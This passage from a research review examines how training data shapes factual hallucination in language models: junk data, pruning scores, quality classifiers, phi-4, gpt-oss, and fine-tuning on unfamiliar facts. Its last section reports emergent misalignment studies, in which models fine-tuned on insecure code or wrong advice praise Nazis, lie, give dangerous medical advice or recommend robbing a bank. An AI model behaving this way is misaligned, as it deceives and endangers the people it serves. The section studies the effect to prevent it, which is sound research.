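| Biographies of only 1,000 people | 100 | about 100% |

With junk, 1,000 exposures took 80 times as much training as 100 exposures without it, and the model still stored less.

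The junk had the same form as the useful text and was neither false nor badly written. It was junk because the model saw each person in it too rarely to learn anything. With 200,000 people in the useful part, each person in the junk appeared only 0.2 times on average. The junk therefore slowed the model's learning of the useful facts rather than filling it with other facts. The web has plenty of similar text, such as product serial numbers, and a fact-checker would have no reason to delete it.

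The marker was a special token at the start of each useful biography, like putting "wikipedia.org" before every paragraph from Wikipedia. The model received no hint that marked text was worth more. Ru and colleagues' explanation for why random garbage does so little harm is that a model can learn two kinds of text separately if it can tell them apart. The marker's success fits this explanation, since useful and junk biographies looked exactly alike without it.

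Labeling sources could therefore undo much of the harm from junk data without deleting any of it. It is unclear whether labeling would also stop a model from repeating falsehoods, because the two kinds of biography did not contradict each other.

### How pruning scores compare

On real web text, nobody knows in advance which pages are junk, so pruning relies on scores. Marion, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *When Less is More*, compared three of them on 7.6 billion tokens from Common Crawl that had already gone through basic filters:

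- Perplexity is e raised to the average penalty per token, according to a separate scoring model.
- EL2N is the average distance between the scoring model's predicted probabilities and the actual next token, measured early in that model's training.
- The memorization score is the share of 32 tokens that the scoring model reproduces exactly after reading the 32 before them.

For each score, they kept the lowest, middle or highest part of the data and trained a new 124-million-parameter model on it. Keeping low-perplexity text, which is the easiest to predict, gave poor results. Keeping the middle of the perplexity range worked best. Compared with training on everything, training on the middle half lowered perplexity on new web text by 0.97%, and training on the middle 30% lowered it by 0.80%. Selecting by either of the other two scores worked about as well as deleting text at random. A better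 scoring model also helped, with data chosen by a 52-billion-parameter model leading to 2.2% lower perplexity than data chosen by a 124-million-parameter one.

As with deduplication, pruning changed how many times the model trained on the remaining text. Each small model trained on about 33 billion tokens, which is 4.4 passes through the full dataset but 8.8 passes through a dataset pruned to half its size.

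These gains are small and concern the prediction of web text. Marion and colleagues' other tests were classification tasks, such as judging whether two questions mean the same thing, so they didn't measure factual recall. A single falsehood also barely changes perplexity. The researchers scored passages of 2,048 tokens. If one token in a passage makes a date false, and the scoring model gave that token a probability of one in a million, its penalty is 13.8, which adds 13.8/2,048, or less than 0.007, to the average penalty per token. This makes the passage's perplexity only about 0.7% higher than if the model had been certain of that token. Ordinary differences in subject and style would easily outweigh this difference.

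### What quality classifiers reward

A quality classifier learns from judgments about a sample of pages. *The FineWeb Datasets* describes how researchers built FineWeb-Edu, a filtered version of the FineWeb web dataset. They had Llama 3 70B score 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, then trained a much smaller classifier to predict these scores. They used it to filter the rest, which left 1.3 trillion tokens.

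Under the scoring instructions, which *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) reuses for other languages, a page accumulates points. It gets the first for containing "some basic information relevant to educational topics", even if it also contains advertisements, the third for introducing key concepts from school curricula, and the fifth for being perfectly suited to teaching in primary or grade school. No point is specifically for accuracy, so a clear, well-organized lesson on how different parts of the tongue detect different tastes could score very well, although the tongue map is a myth.

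*DataComp-LM* describes DCLM, a dataset filtered with a classifier that learned from examples instead of scores. Its developers trained it to distinguish ordinary web pages from text they considered good, which was instruction data for chatbots and popular answers from a Reddit forum that explains things in simple terms. The classifier therefore favors text that reads like a helpful explanation.

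Some of the bias towards style comes from the language model that supplies the scores. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz asked people to use the FineWeb-Edu instructions to score the pages whose ratings had changed most when a model rewrote them in the style of Wikipedia. On average, people's scores were 0.77 points lower than Llama 3.1 70B's. The typical difference may be smaller, because these pages were selected for their large changes in rating.

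Filtering for educational value improves scores on tests of school and university subjects. Accuracy rose from 33% to 37% on MMLU and from 46% to 57% on ARC, a set of school science questions. MMLU offers four choices, so if a model guesses at random whenever it doesn't know the answer, a score of s means that it knows a share (s − 0.25)/0.75 of the answers. By this estimate, the share rose from about 11% to 16%. But these questions mix recall with reasoning and cover the same subjects that the filter selects for, so they provide little evidence about recall of birthdays or facts about obscure towns. They also don't measure whether a model would have abstained, because it has to choose an option.

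It is less clear which classifier helps a model learn more facts. *CCI3.0-HQ* (2024) tried both approaches on Chinese data. The FineWeb-Edu method did better on two Chinese exams, scoring 33.1% against 29.8% on C-Eval and 32.8% against 31.1% on CMMLU. Both models scored 25.9% on MMLU, which is too close to guessing to help compare the filters.

### phi-4 and the facts missing from synthetic text

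Microsoft's recent phi models take selection much further, since language models wrote most of their training text. *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, 2024) describes a model with 14 billion parameters. Synthetic text such as exercises and discussions supplied 40% of its pretraining tokens, and rewritten web pages another 15%. Heavily filtered but unaltered web pages supplied only 15%, and the rest was code, books and academic text.

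Unlike most filtering, this process included some attempts to remove errors. The developers ran code to check that it worked. Many of the questions they collected from the web lacked accurate solutions, so they had a model answer each question several times and used the most common answer. This removes random mistakes but keeps any mistake that the model makes consistently. They also report that even minor errors in the source text could severely damage the synthetic documents derived from it.

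In trial runs by Abdin and colleagues, models trained only on synthetic text did worse on tests of knowledge and hallucinated more. If false training text were the main cause of confabulation, these models should have done especially well on factual questions. The table shows the changes in percentage points. TriviaQA tests general knowledge, and MATH consists of competition problems.

| Pretraining text | Compared with | MATH | MMLU | TriviaQA |
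|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic text only | phi-3-medium | +4.9 | +0.8 | −14.8 |
| Half synthetic text, half rewritten web pages | phi-3-medium | +8.1 | +0.3 | −7.7 |
| Mostly synthetic text | phi-4's final mixture | +4.0 | +3.3 | −3.0 |
| Synthetic text and filtered web pages, no rewrites | phi-4's final mixture | −0.7 | −0.6 | +6.9 |

The models in the first two rows have 13 billion parameters, about as many as phi-3-medium, whose data combined web pages and synthetic text. Rewritten web pages, which keep many of the original facts, removed about half of the loss on TriviaQA. The most likely explanation for the loss is that a set of exercises mentions fewer people, places and dates than the web does. The synthetic text may also have contained errors introduced by the model that wrote it, and these runs can't separate the two effects.

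The finished phi-4 also did well on reasoning and poorly on recall. It scored 80.4 on MATH, against 75.6 for Qwen 2.5, a model of the same size, and 74.6 for the much larger GPT-4o. On the short factual questions of SimpleQA, it scored only 3.0, against 5.4 for Qwen 2.5, 7.6 for the older phi-3 and 39.4 for GPT-4o.

With a score of 3.0, phi-4 failed to answer 97% of the questions correctly, but some of these failures were probably abstentions rather than false answers. The developers added examples to the later training to mitigate hallucination. They report that without such measures the model almost never admitted ignorance, so it was still guessing after pretraining on carefully chosen text. The abstentions should therefore be attributed to the later training and not to the data selection.

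phi-4 did better in an outside comparison. *A Geometric Analysis of Small-sized Language Model Hallucinations* (2026) tested small models on questions that each could answer correctly at least some of the time. phi-4 had the lowest hallucination rate, 66.4%, against an average of 80.9%. But it was also larger than several of the other models, such as the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, which had a rate of 81.4%. Its advantage may therefore come from its size or later training rather than its data.

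### gpt-oss on factual questions

OpenAI's gpt-oss models, released in 2025, also combine strong reasoning with weak recall. *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports how they did when answering from memory on SimpleQA and PersonQA, which asks about people. OpenAI's "hallucination rate" is the share of all questions answered wrongly, unlike the measure of the same name that Artificial Analysis uses. The last column is the remainder, which should be mostly abstentions.

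| Model and test | Right | Wrong | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b, SimpleQA | 6.7% | 91.4% | 1.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b, SimpleQA | 16.8% | 78.2% | 5.0% |
| o4-mini, SimpleQA | 23.4% | 75.0% | 1.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b, PersonQA | 15.5% | 53.2% | 31.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, PersonQA | 29.8% | 49.1% | 21.1% |
| o4-mini, PersonQA | 35.6% | 36.1% | 28.3% |

OpenAI's explanation is that smaller models know less about the world and tend to hallucinate more. But Llama 3.3, which has 70 billion parameters, scored 20.9 on SimpleQA in tests by Abdin and colleagues, higher than gpt-oss-120b, which has about 117 billion. The gpt-oss model is a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, but this explains little of the difference. Allen-Zhu and Li found that ordinary models store only 1.3 to 1.5 times as much knowledge per parameter as mixture-of-experts models.

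OpenAI's choice of training text may have left out many facts, but this is uncertain because OpenAI has published little about how it chose the text, and two laboratories ran the tests separately. The phi-4 trials are much better evidence, since the same developers changed the data and kept the model's size nearly constant.

### Whether imbalance matters more than noise

These findings seem to support the argument in *PretrainRL* that the root of factual hallucination is uneven frequencies rather than noisy data. As in "Happy Groundhog Year", a common pattern displaces a rarer fact. If a corpus contains 1,000 times more statements that brand A's shoes are red than that brand B's are blue, a model may learn P(color | shoes) instead of P(color | brand, shoes) and call brand B's shoes red.

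The proposed remedy first collects the false answers that a pretrained model tends to give to a type of question. It then trains the model further to make these answers less likely relative to the right one, while continuing ordinary next-token training on the right answer. The table shows accuracy on PopQA, a set of questions mostly about little-known subjects.

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Llama 3 8B |
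|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 13.1% | 16.3% | 23.7% |
| Further next-token training on the true facts | 30.0% | 38.5% | 13.4% |
| PretrainRL | 37.7% | 48.6% | 50.2% |

Showing the two Qwen models the facts again produced about 70% of the gain, and an extra step that made false answers less likely produced the rest. The ordinary training harmed Llama 3, for unclear reasons.

The size of these gains is weak evidence about confabulation in general, because the researchers trained the models on about 13,000 facts from PopQA itself, repeated three times, and the whole test has only about 14,000 questions. The experiment shows that a model can learn rare facts it is trained on, but not that it will stop inventing answers about other subjects. The method also lowered Qwen3-4B's score on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, from 71.8% to 66.1%.

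*PretrainRL* also suggests that the original models often have the right answer in memory. When asked what Yungay is the capital of, one model ranked the correct answer, "Yungay Province", 29th, with a probability of about 6 × 10⁻³³. This is weak evidence of memory, since a model could produce that answer by adding "Province" to the name in the question.

The paper holds that making models larger does little to solve the problem. The original Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters answered 13.1%, 16.3% and 19.4% of the PopQA questions correctly, a gain of about three or four points for each doubling in size. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a similar pattern in the BLOOM models, whose accuracy on rare facts rose steadily with the logarithm of their size.

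*PretrainRL* never varied the number of false statements in the data, so it did not test its claim that noise is not the root cause of confabulation. The claim fits errors about rare facts well but fits popular myths poorly, because a model that says knuckle-cracking causes arthritis may be repeating false statements in its training data.

The paper also advises against changing the balance of the corpus because this can introduce new biases. *Cram Less to Fit More* changed the balance and improved recall, apparently without harming general language ability, though only in a small model trained on Wikipedia. On the open web, giving more weight to rare statements would also give more weight to rare mistakes. If one page misprints a date that a thousand others give correctly, a rule that treats the misprint as a rare fact worth learning would reduce the influence of the correct pages, which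 now protect the model from the error.

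## Fine-tuning on true facts the model did not know

Developers often fine-tune a pretrained model on questions with correct answers. This can make the model less accurate if it did not learn some of those answers in pretraining. Researchers had suspected this for several years before *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect in a controlled experiment.

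### Sorting facts by how well the model knows them

The researchers used PaLM 2-S, a Google language model, and short factual questions such as "Where is Paris located?" To find out what the model already knew, they asked each question with ten sets of example questions and answers in the prompt. For each set, they recorded one answer generated by always choosing the most probable next token and 16 answers sampled at random.

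| Category | Most probable answers | Sampled answers | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Always right | Any | 24% |
| Maybe known | Sometimes right | Any | 23% |
| Weakly known | Never right | Right at least once | 17% |
| Unknown | Never right | Never right | 36% |

Every fine-tuning set had 6,142 examples and the same mix of question types, and only the share of unknown facts varied. The test questions were about other people and places, so fine-tuning could not supply the answers. A model that scored worse after further training had mostly lost answers it could give before.

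### Accuracy as the model learns the unknown facts

The model learned the unknown examples more slowly than the known ones. Its accuracy on the test questions usually peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when it had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. Gekhman and colleagues continued training to 50 passes, by which time the model had learned all the examples. The table shows the results for sets drawn from a single category.

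| Fine-tuning examples | All test questions, best point | All test questions, 50 passes | Highly known questions, best point | Highly known questions, 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| Maybe known | 43.6% | 43.2% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| Weakly known | 39.2% | 35.4% | 95.0% | 73.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 95.6% | 55.8% |

After 50 passes of fine-tuning on facts it did not know, the model gave wrong answers to 44% of the questions it had reliably answered before. The best training set consisted of facts the model knew imperfectly, probably because these taught it to retrieve facts it was unsure of.

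Across sets with different mixtures, a simple formula predicted accuracy fairly well:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known examples learned / all examples) − 8.3 × (unknown examples learned / all examples)

In a set where half the facts are unknown, learning that half should therefore lower accuracy by 8.3 × 0.5, or about 4 points. It actually fell from 43.0% to 38.8%. Accuracy also fell on types of question that were absent from the fine-tuning data, such as who founded a company, but by at most 6 points, compared with 14 for the types in the data.

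Stopping training at the best point avoided nearly all of the decline. Deleting the unknown examples made almost no difference at that point, but prevented most of the decline after 50 passes. Early stopping is less practical when a developer trains a model on many tasks at once, because each task may have a different best stopping point.

Gekhman and colleagues also kept the unknown questions but changed their answers to "I don't know". At the best stopping point, the model then answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. Of all the test questions, it therefore got 36% right and 22% wrong and abstained on 41%, whereas the model trained on the true answers got 43% right and 57% wrong. Training on "I don't know" thus reduced wrong answers by about 35 percentage points and right answers by about 7.

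The results above came from one model, but *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1. The researchers fine-tuned the models on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, then tested them on other facts the models had known well before fine-tuning. The smallest model's accuracy peaked at 93% and then fell by about 15 points. When the researchers left out the unknown facts, its accuracy ended at 96%.

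### Guessing and forgetting

The usual explanation is that the model learns to answer questions even when it has not stored the answer. When a training question is about the birthplace of a person the model has no information about, it can still reduce its training loss by learning to name a plausible town. It may then do the same for other unfamiliar people.

In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) changed only the answers to unfamiliar training questions. When the right choice for those questions was always B or C, Llama 2's answers to unfamiliar new questions approached an even split between B and C. When the answer to those training questions was "I don't know", the model increasingly abstained on unfamiliar new ones. When they spread the same number of "I don't know" answers over the data without regard to familiarity,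 the model abstained about equally often on familiar and unfamiliar questions.

Rewards had a similar effect in reinforcement learning. A right answer earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 3. When abstaining also lost 3 points, the model guessed, since a wrong answer was no worse than abstaining. When abstaining lost no points, the model increasingly abstained, as Kalai and colleagues' argument about scoring would lead us to expect.

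Learned guessing explains well why a model invents answers to questions it could never answer. It is less clear why it should make a model wrong about facts it knew. Kaplan and colleagues think that the new facts interfere with similar old ones. They taught a model that invented places were in real countries. Some places had names built from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned all the new facts in both cases, but it forgot very different amounts about real places:

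| Names of the invented places | Accuracy lost after 10,000 new facts |
|---|---|
| Built from real names | 10.3 points |
| The same, with one piece replaced by a random one | 7.2 points |
| The same, with two pieces replaced | 3.8 points |
| Random identifiers | 2.1 points |

With a million new facts, the loss rose to 39 points for the name-like places but stayed between 0 and 4 for the identifiers. This counts against the idea that the new facts simply use up the model's capacity, because the identifiers use capacity too.

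Kaplan and colleagues explain the result by treating the model as a memory that links an internal representation of each place to a country. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece also makes "Greece" a slightly stronger answer for Milan:

change in the score of "Greece" for Milan ∝ learning rate × similarity of Bergadena and Milan

Each such change is tiny, but many of them together can make a wrong country more probable than Italy. This is less likely to happen with a fact the model was already confident of.

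This experiment does not rule out learned guessing. Random identifiers look unlike anything else in the data, so a model could learn to guess about them without changing how it treats real names. Allen-Zhu and Li's marker for useful text similarly let a model treat two kinds of text differently.

This loss seems largely avoidable. Kaplan and colleagues saved a copy of the model after one pass through the known facts, then continued training with a penalty for output probabilities that differed from the copy's. The loss shrank from about 15 points to 2, and the model learned the new facts almost as well as without the penalty. On Alpaca, an ordinary set of instructions and responses, the penalty reduced the loss from 7.4 points to 1.7. But a model that can recite new facts may still use them badly. *Evaluating Hallucinations in Domain-Adapted Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a fine-tuned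 model did not reliably reason about newly introduced material.

### When every example of one kind is unfamiliar

A small share of unknown facts in the fine-tuning data can do a lot of harm if all the facts of one kind are unknown. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, death year, field of study and university. They taught a small Qwen 2.5 model the facts about 2,000 of these people, fine-tuned it on questions about 1,000 of those and tested it on the other 1,000. In each variant of the experiment, they chose one kind of fact and replaced all the training questions about it with questions about people the model had never seen.

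| Kind of fact replaced | Accuracy on that kind, all examples known | Accuracy on that kind, its examples unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Birth year | 54.9% | 25.2% |
| Death year | 65.0% | 32.2% |
| Field of study | 51.9% | 24.4% |
| University | 44.2% | 17.9% |

Accuracy on the other three kinds fell by no more than about 3 points. Dang and colleagues then varied the share of unknown examples within one kind. When they kept the remaining known examples, accuracy declined slowly until the unknown ones dominated, but when they deleted the known examples, even a few unknown ones reduced accuracy severely. Some of that drop may have come from having so few examples of that kind left, since they didn't test training on equally few known ones.

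In separate tests with reasoning questions, the harm from training on unknown facts spread mainly through shared wording. Accuracy fell by 16.6 points on questions with similar wording but a different meaning, and by only 6.7 points on questions with the same meaning but different wording.

Dang and colleagues trace the errors to attention, the mechanism that determines how much each part of the text contributes to the next token. Models trained on unknown facts gave less weight to the person's name. Ending the training with known examples, which made up 20% of the data, restored that weight and brought accuracy close to that of a model trained only on known facts. Accuracy improved even on kinds of facts that those examples did not cover.

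However, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) found in *How do language models learn facts?* that attention changed little while their models forgot. They also reproduced the forgetting in a small network without attention. Weakened attention to names therefore cannot fully explain the forgetting, though it may contribute in some models.

### Training a model on its own claims

A long training example can mix facts that a model knows with facts that it doesn't. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* tested plot summaries, medical definitions and biographies. The researchers took text from Wikipedia or text that the model had written and broke it into single claims. They filtered the claims either by checking them against Wikipedia or by using a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the model's internal activations whether a claim is true. They then merged the remaining claims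 into new training texts, with the same number of claims in each version. The table gives the share of claims in the models' plot summaries that Wikipedia supported.

| Training text | Mistral 7B | Gemma 7B | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 13.6% | 28.7% | 47.4% |
| Wikipedia's own text | 34.4% | 21.4% | 25.8% |
| Wikipedia's text, filtered by the probe | 64.8% | 36.9% | 37.3% |
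| Model's text, claims kept at random | 52.1% | 34.5% | 50.5% |
| Model's text, checked against Wikipedia | 67.5% | 50.9% | 59.1% |
| Model's text, filtered by the probe | 70.9% | 52.3% | 59.2% |

Training on Wikipedia's text made Gemma and Llama 2 less accurate than they were without fine-tuning. All three models did better when trained on their own claims, even unchecked, than on Wikipedia's true ones. The probe beat the Wikipedia check by a small margin for plots and by 4 to 8 points for biographies and medical terms, although Wikipedia supported only 63.5% to 85.6% of the claims the probe let through.

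Truth still matters despite these results. Checking a model's own claims against Wikipedia worked much better than keeping claims at random, and the researchers had trained the probe on labels from that same check. The probe also preferred vaguer claims, and a model that learns to write vaguely will make fewer checkable mistakes. For example, the probe accepted "Raumer published books" about a German geologist but rejected the claim that he was a professor at Halle, which the Wikipedia check accepted.

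The comparison with Wikipedia's text may also exaggerate the harm of unfamiliar facts. Each subject had one Wikipedia text and ten texts written by the model, so the researchers trained on Wikipedia's text for ten times as many steps. In Gekhman and colleagues' experiments, long training made unknown facts harmful.

### Falsehoods that training rewards

Training a model on its own text is riskier when nobody checks that text. Atmakuru and Goyal found that reinforcement learning raised models' recall of falsehoods in their own rewarded reasoning by an average of 4.83 percentage points. Cleaning the pretraining corpus could not have prevented this increase. Between 25% and 55% of the sentences in the reasoning contained such falsehoods, depending on the model and the questions.

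The effect was strongest for hard questions, possibly because of how the training method weights each attempt. It takes several attempts at the same question, subtracts their average reward from each attempt's reward, and divides by the standard deviation. If one attempt in eight is right and earns a reward of 1, its weight is (1 − 0.125)/0.33, or about 2.6. If seven are right, each has a weight of about 0.4. A falsehood in the only successful attempt at a hard question may therefore be reinforced about seven times as strongly as one in a successful attempt at an easy question.

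The models also became less likely to reject these falsehoods. When "None of the above" was the right answer on the multiple-choice test, they chose it 7.23 percentage points less often after the reward. They generally retained the falsehoods through a second round of training. A penalty for drifting from the original model, with a weight of 0.001, reduced the effect by only about half a point. A stronger penalty might do more, since Kaplan and colleagues gave theirs a weight of 1.

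### Pretraining, where every fact is new

At the start of pretraining a model knows no facts, so developers cannot choose examples that it already knows. Zucchet and colleagues trained small models from scratch on error-free biographies of invented people. The models first learned how common each answer was overall, such as how many people attended each university. Their progress then stalled before they began to connect names with facts, and the stall lasted longer when there were more people to learn about.

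At that same moment, the model began to give confident wrong answers about people it had never seen. Until then, it had assigned probabilities to the possible answers according to how common each one was, which is the best anyone can do without knowing anything about the person. A model can therefore learn to answer beyond what it knows during pretraining, even from error-free data. Deleting the unfamiliar facts would not prevent this, because the model would then have nothing to learn.

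The forgetting seen in fine-tuning probably carries over only partly to ordinary pretraining. When Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned their models on new people, knowledge of the old ones collapsed within a few hundred steps, before the models had learned much about the new ones. Mixing in biographies of the old people helped only partly. Ordinary pretraining mixes its sources throughout, so common facts recur and the model can relearn them. Rare facts may not recur before the model forgets them, and the web contains huge numbers of similar names that interfere with them. Nobody seems to have measured how much this interference contributes to the errors of a large pretrained model.

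The risk is clearer in continued pretraining, where all the new text comes at the end. Dang and colleagues repeated their experiment in this setting and found that the harm grew with the number of training updates. Replacing the known birth years with unknown ones lowered accuracy on birth years from 65.5% to 56.0% in a short run, and from 81.7% to 13.0% with ten times as much data. Their training text was all questions and answers in a few fixed forms, so a more varied corpus might do less damage.

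### What a truth filter leaves in

Suppose a developer has 10,000 questions and answers for fine-tuning, of which 500 answers are false. A perfect truth filter deletes those 500. If 36% of the remaining facts are unknown to the model, as in Gekhman and colleagues' data, 3,420 true answers remain that could teach it to guess or make it forget. Correcting the 500 false answers could add more unknown facts. Correction may therefore be worse than deletion in fine-tuning, although correction works better where a model needs to get the right fact from its training data.

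A familiarity filter would keep only the answers the model already gives at least some of the time. It would also remove most random errors, since a model is unlikely to produce the same misprinted date without training on it. But it would keep any popular myth the model had learned, so the developer would still need to check that the answers are true. The developer would also have to rerun the filter for each model, because a fact that a large model knows may be new to a small one.

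## Wrong training examples and misbehavior

Fine-tuning on true but unfamiliar facts can teach a model to guess. Fine-tuning on wrong answers can also change its behavior on unrelated subjects, so that it recommends crimes or argues for enslaving people even though no training example did. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Like made-up facts, this behavior comes from how the model generalizes, so removing bad examples could prevent misconduct that those examples never contained.

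### From insecure code to bad advice

Jan Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025 when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests with answers that contained security holes and no warning about them. The model then praised Nazis, lied in answer to factual questions and gave dangerous medical advice, according to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026). Its accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of popular misconceptions, dropped to 47.4%, although the training data contained only code. Fine-tuning on secure code had no such effect. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), GPT-4o and a Qwen coding model with 32 billion parameters changed the most.

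In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tested whether training on wrong answers to everyday questions also causes misalignment. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics. Each question got a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. After fine-tuning models on these answers, they asked the models 44 questions on other subjects and counted responses that showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Training on wrong answers from any of the eight fields caused misalignment, but training on correct answers did not. For example, when asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on wrong car advice listed robbing a bank first.

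The size of the effect varies a lot. Wang and colleagues cite experiments by Edward Turner and colleagues in which a 14-billion-parameter model gave misaligned answers 40% of the time while remaining almost perfectly coherent. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues trained four open models on subtly harmful advice about medicine, law or security. Between 17% and 35% of the models' answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with at most 0.4% after training on good advice.

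Models trained this way may also confabulate more. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets that cause emergent misalignment. They then measured hallucination and seven other behaviors on questions outside the subject of the training data, and expressed each change as a share of the room the model had to get worse:

shift = (rate after training − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

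The shift is the increase in a model's hallucination rate divided by the largest increase possible. If a model hallucinated on 20% of questions before training and 60% after, the shift is 0.4/0.8, or 0.5. The average shift was 0.73 for Ministral 3 14B, 0.41 for Llama 3.3 70B and almost zero for the two newest models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.8 27B. Ministral also did about seven points worse on tests of ability, so part of its shift may come from lost knowledge.

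### How many wrong answers it takes

Real fine-tuning data mix correct answers with wrong ones, so several groups varied the proportions. Wang and colleagues kept the total at 6,000 examples and mixed wrong answers with correct ones from the same field. Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, did much the same with five proportions. Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with ordinary chat conversations. The results below are all for GPT-4o on standard test questions.

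| Wrong examples | Mixed with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Subtly wrong health advice | Correct health advice | Misalignment at 25% wrong |
| Insecure code | Secure code | Mild misalignment at 75% wrong |
| Wrong advice on finance, health or law | Correct advice in the same field | Noticeable misalignment only above 75% wrong |
| Insecure code | Ordinary chat | Under 0.4% of answers misaligned, even at 90% wrong |

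The third row comes from Ouyang and colleagues. Their graphs show little change in behavior until most of the data is wrong, which contradicts their conclusion that 10% wrong data already causes a dramatic loss of safety. The graphs deserve more weight than that conclusion. Two of the three authors work for Invisible Technologies, a company that supplies training data.

The last row is only partly reassuring, because the model of Dubiński and colleagues still gave misaligned answers when the test questions resembled the training data in form. It did so 22% of the time after training on 20% insecure code, and some misalignment remained even at 5%. The chat data had taught the model to behave well in ordinary conversation without removing what it learned from the code. Wang and colleagues found that an internal feature of GPT-4o associated with misalignment became more active even when only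 5% of the data was bad, although the model still passed their behavioral test.

A developer therefore can't take 25% as a safe limit. Suppose that 1,500 of 6,000 answers are wrong and a filter removes 80% of the wrong ones and no correct ones. That leaves 300 wrong answers among 4,800, or about 6%. The model would probably pass the standard questions, but it might still misbehave in contexts that resemble the remaining wrong examples.

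The share of bad examples seems to matter more than their number. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, which made about 45% of its answers misaligned. Training on only a random 5% of those examples, or 295, had about the same effect. Deleting a random fifth of the full set barely changed the rate. Deleting the fifth estimated to be most influential lowered it only to about 40%, and deleting the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%. Removing some of the examples from an all-bad set therefore does very little, but mixing in good ones can help a great deal. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), where half of the data was ordinary chat, only one of six models trained on harmful advice became significantly misaligned, at a rate of 18%.

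### Reversing the effect with correct data

A small amount of correct data can undo most of the damage. Wang and colleagues took a version of GPT-4o that had been trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code and trained it further on correct data. About 120 examples of secure code reduced its misalignment score to 0.1%, and a similar amount of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%. On a wider set of tests, some kinds of misconduct were still slightly above their original level after five times as much training.

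Dubiński and colleagues used up to 10,000 ordinary chat examples for the same purpose. The model then did about as well on TruthfulQA as it had before any of this training, and it gave almost no misaligned answers to standard questions. On questions that resembled the insecure-code data, 0.4% of its answers were still misaligned. Correcting a model afterward works well enough for most purposes, but it makes the remaining misalignment harder to find, which is a reason to remove the bad examples before training.

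### Honest mistakes and deliberate ones

Most errors in real data are honest mistakes, while the wrong answers in these experiments came from models instructed to be wrong. This difference may matter. In one control dataset from Betley and colleagues, users asked for the same insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. Models trained on it showed no broad misalignment, perhaps because the code no longer implied bad intentions. Dubiński and colleagues later found that GPT-4.1, trained on the same data, gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time in contexts that resembled that data, so a legitimate purpose reduced the effect but didn't always remove it.

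Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, come closest to testing ordinary errors. They sorted wrong answers to harmless questions into five groups by severity and trained Qwen3.6-27B on each group. For a mathematics problem whose answer is 108, a mildly wrong solution makes one slip and gets 110, while a very wrong one misreads nearly every number. In trivia, a mild error puts the Eiffel Tower in Madrid, and an extreme one has it floating in the Gulf of Mexico. The model gave misaligned answers 4% of the time after training on the mildest mathematics errors and over 60% of the time after training on the worst.

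One proposed explanation is that a model becomes misaligned when it learns to state things it still represents as false. After training, the model wrote wrong answers but still gave the right ones more probability on multiple-choice questions. The more strongly the original model disbelieved the training answers, the more misaligned it became. How deliberate the wrong answers look would explain this correlation about as well, since the worst answers also look the most deliberate. Nobody honestly believes, for example, that the Eiffel Tower floats in the Gulf of Mexico.

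A second experiment kept the falsehood the same and changed how the training text presented it. For each of 12 recent events, one dataset came from a model that was told to assert a false outcome and never admit that it was false. The other came from a model that was told the outcome was true and described its consequences as part of a coherent story. The researchers removed these instructions before training. The second dataset caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 events. An honest mistake is more like the second dataset because its author believes it. This is some evidence that honest mistakes do less harm to a model's conduct than deliberate falsehoods.

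In OpenAI's experiments, subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones, which seems to contradict this. However, the grader set aside absurd or satirical answers, which models trained on obvious errors gave more often. The subject may also matter, since subtly wrong health advice could hurt someone, unlike an answer of 110 instead of 108.

Training settings matter too. Domingues and colleagues could barely change Qwen3.8 27B, a close relative of the model that reached 60%, but they trained with a fifth of the learning rate. They suggest that their method may also have affected too little of Qwen3.8's unusual architecture. Their result is therefore not enough to conclude that newer models are immune.

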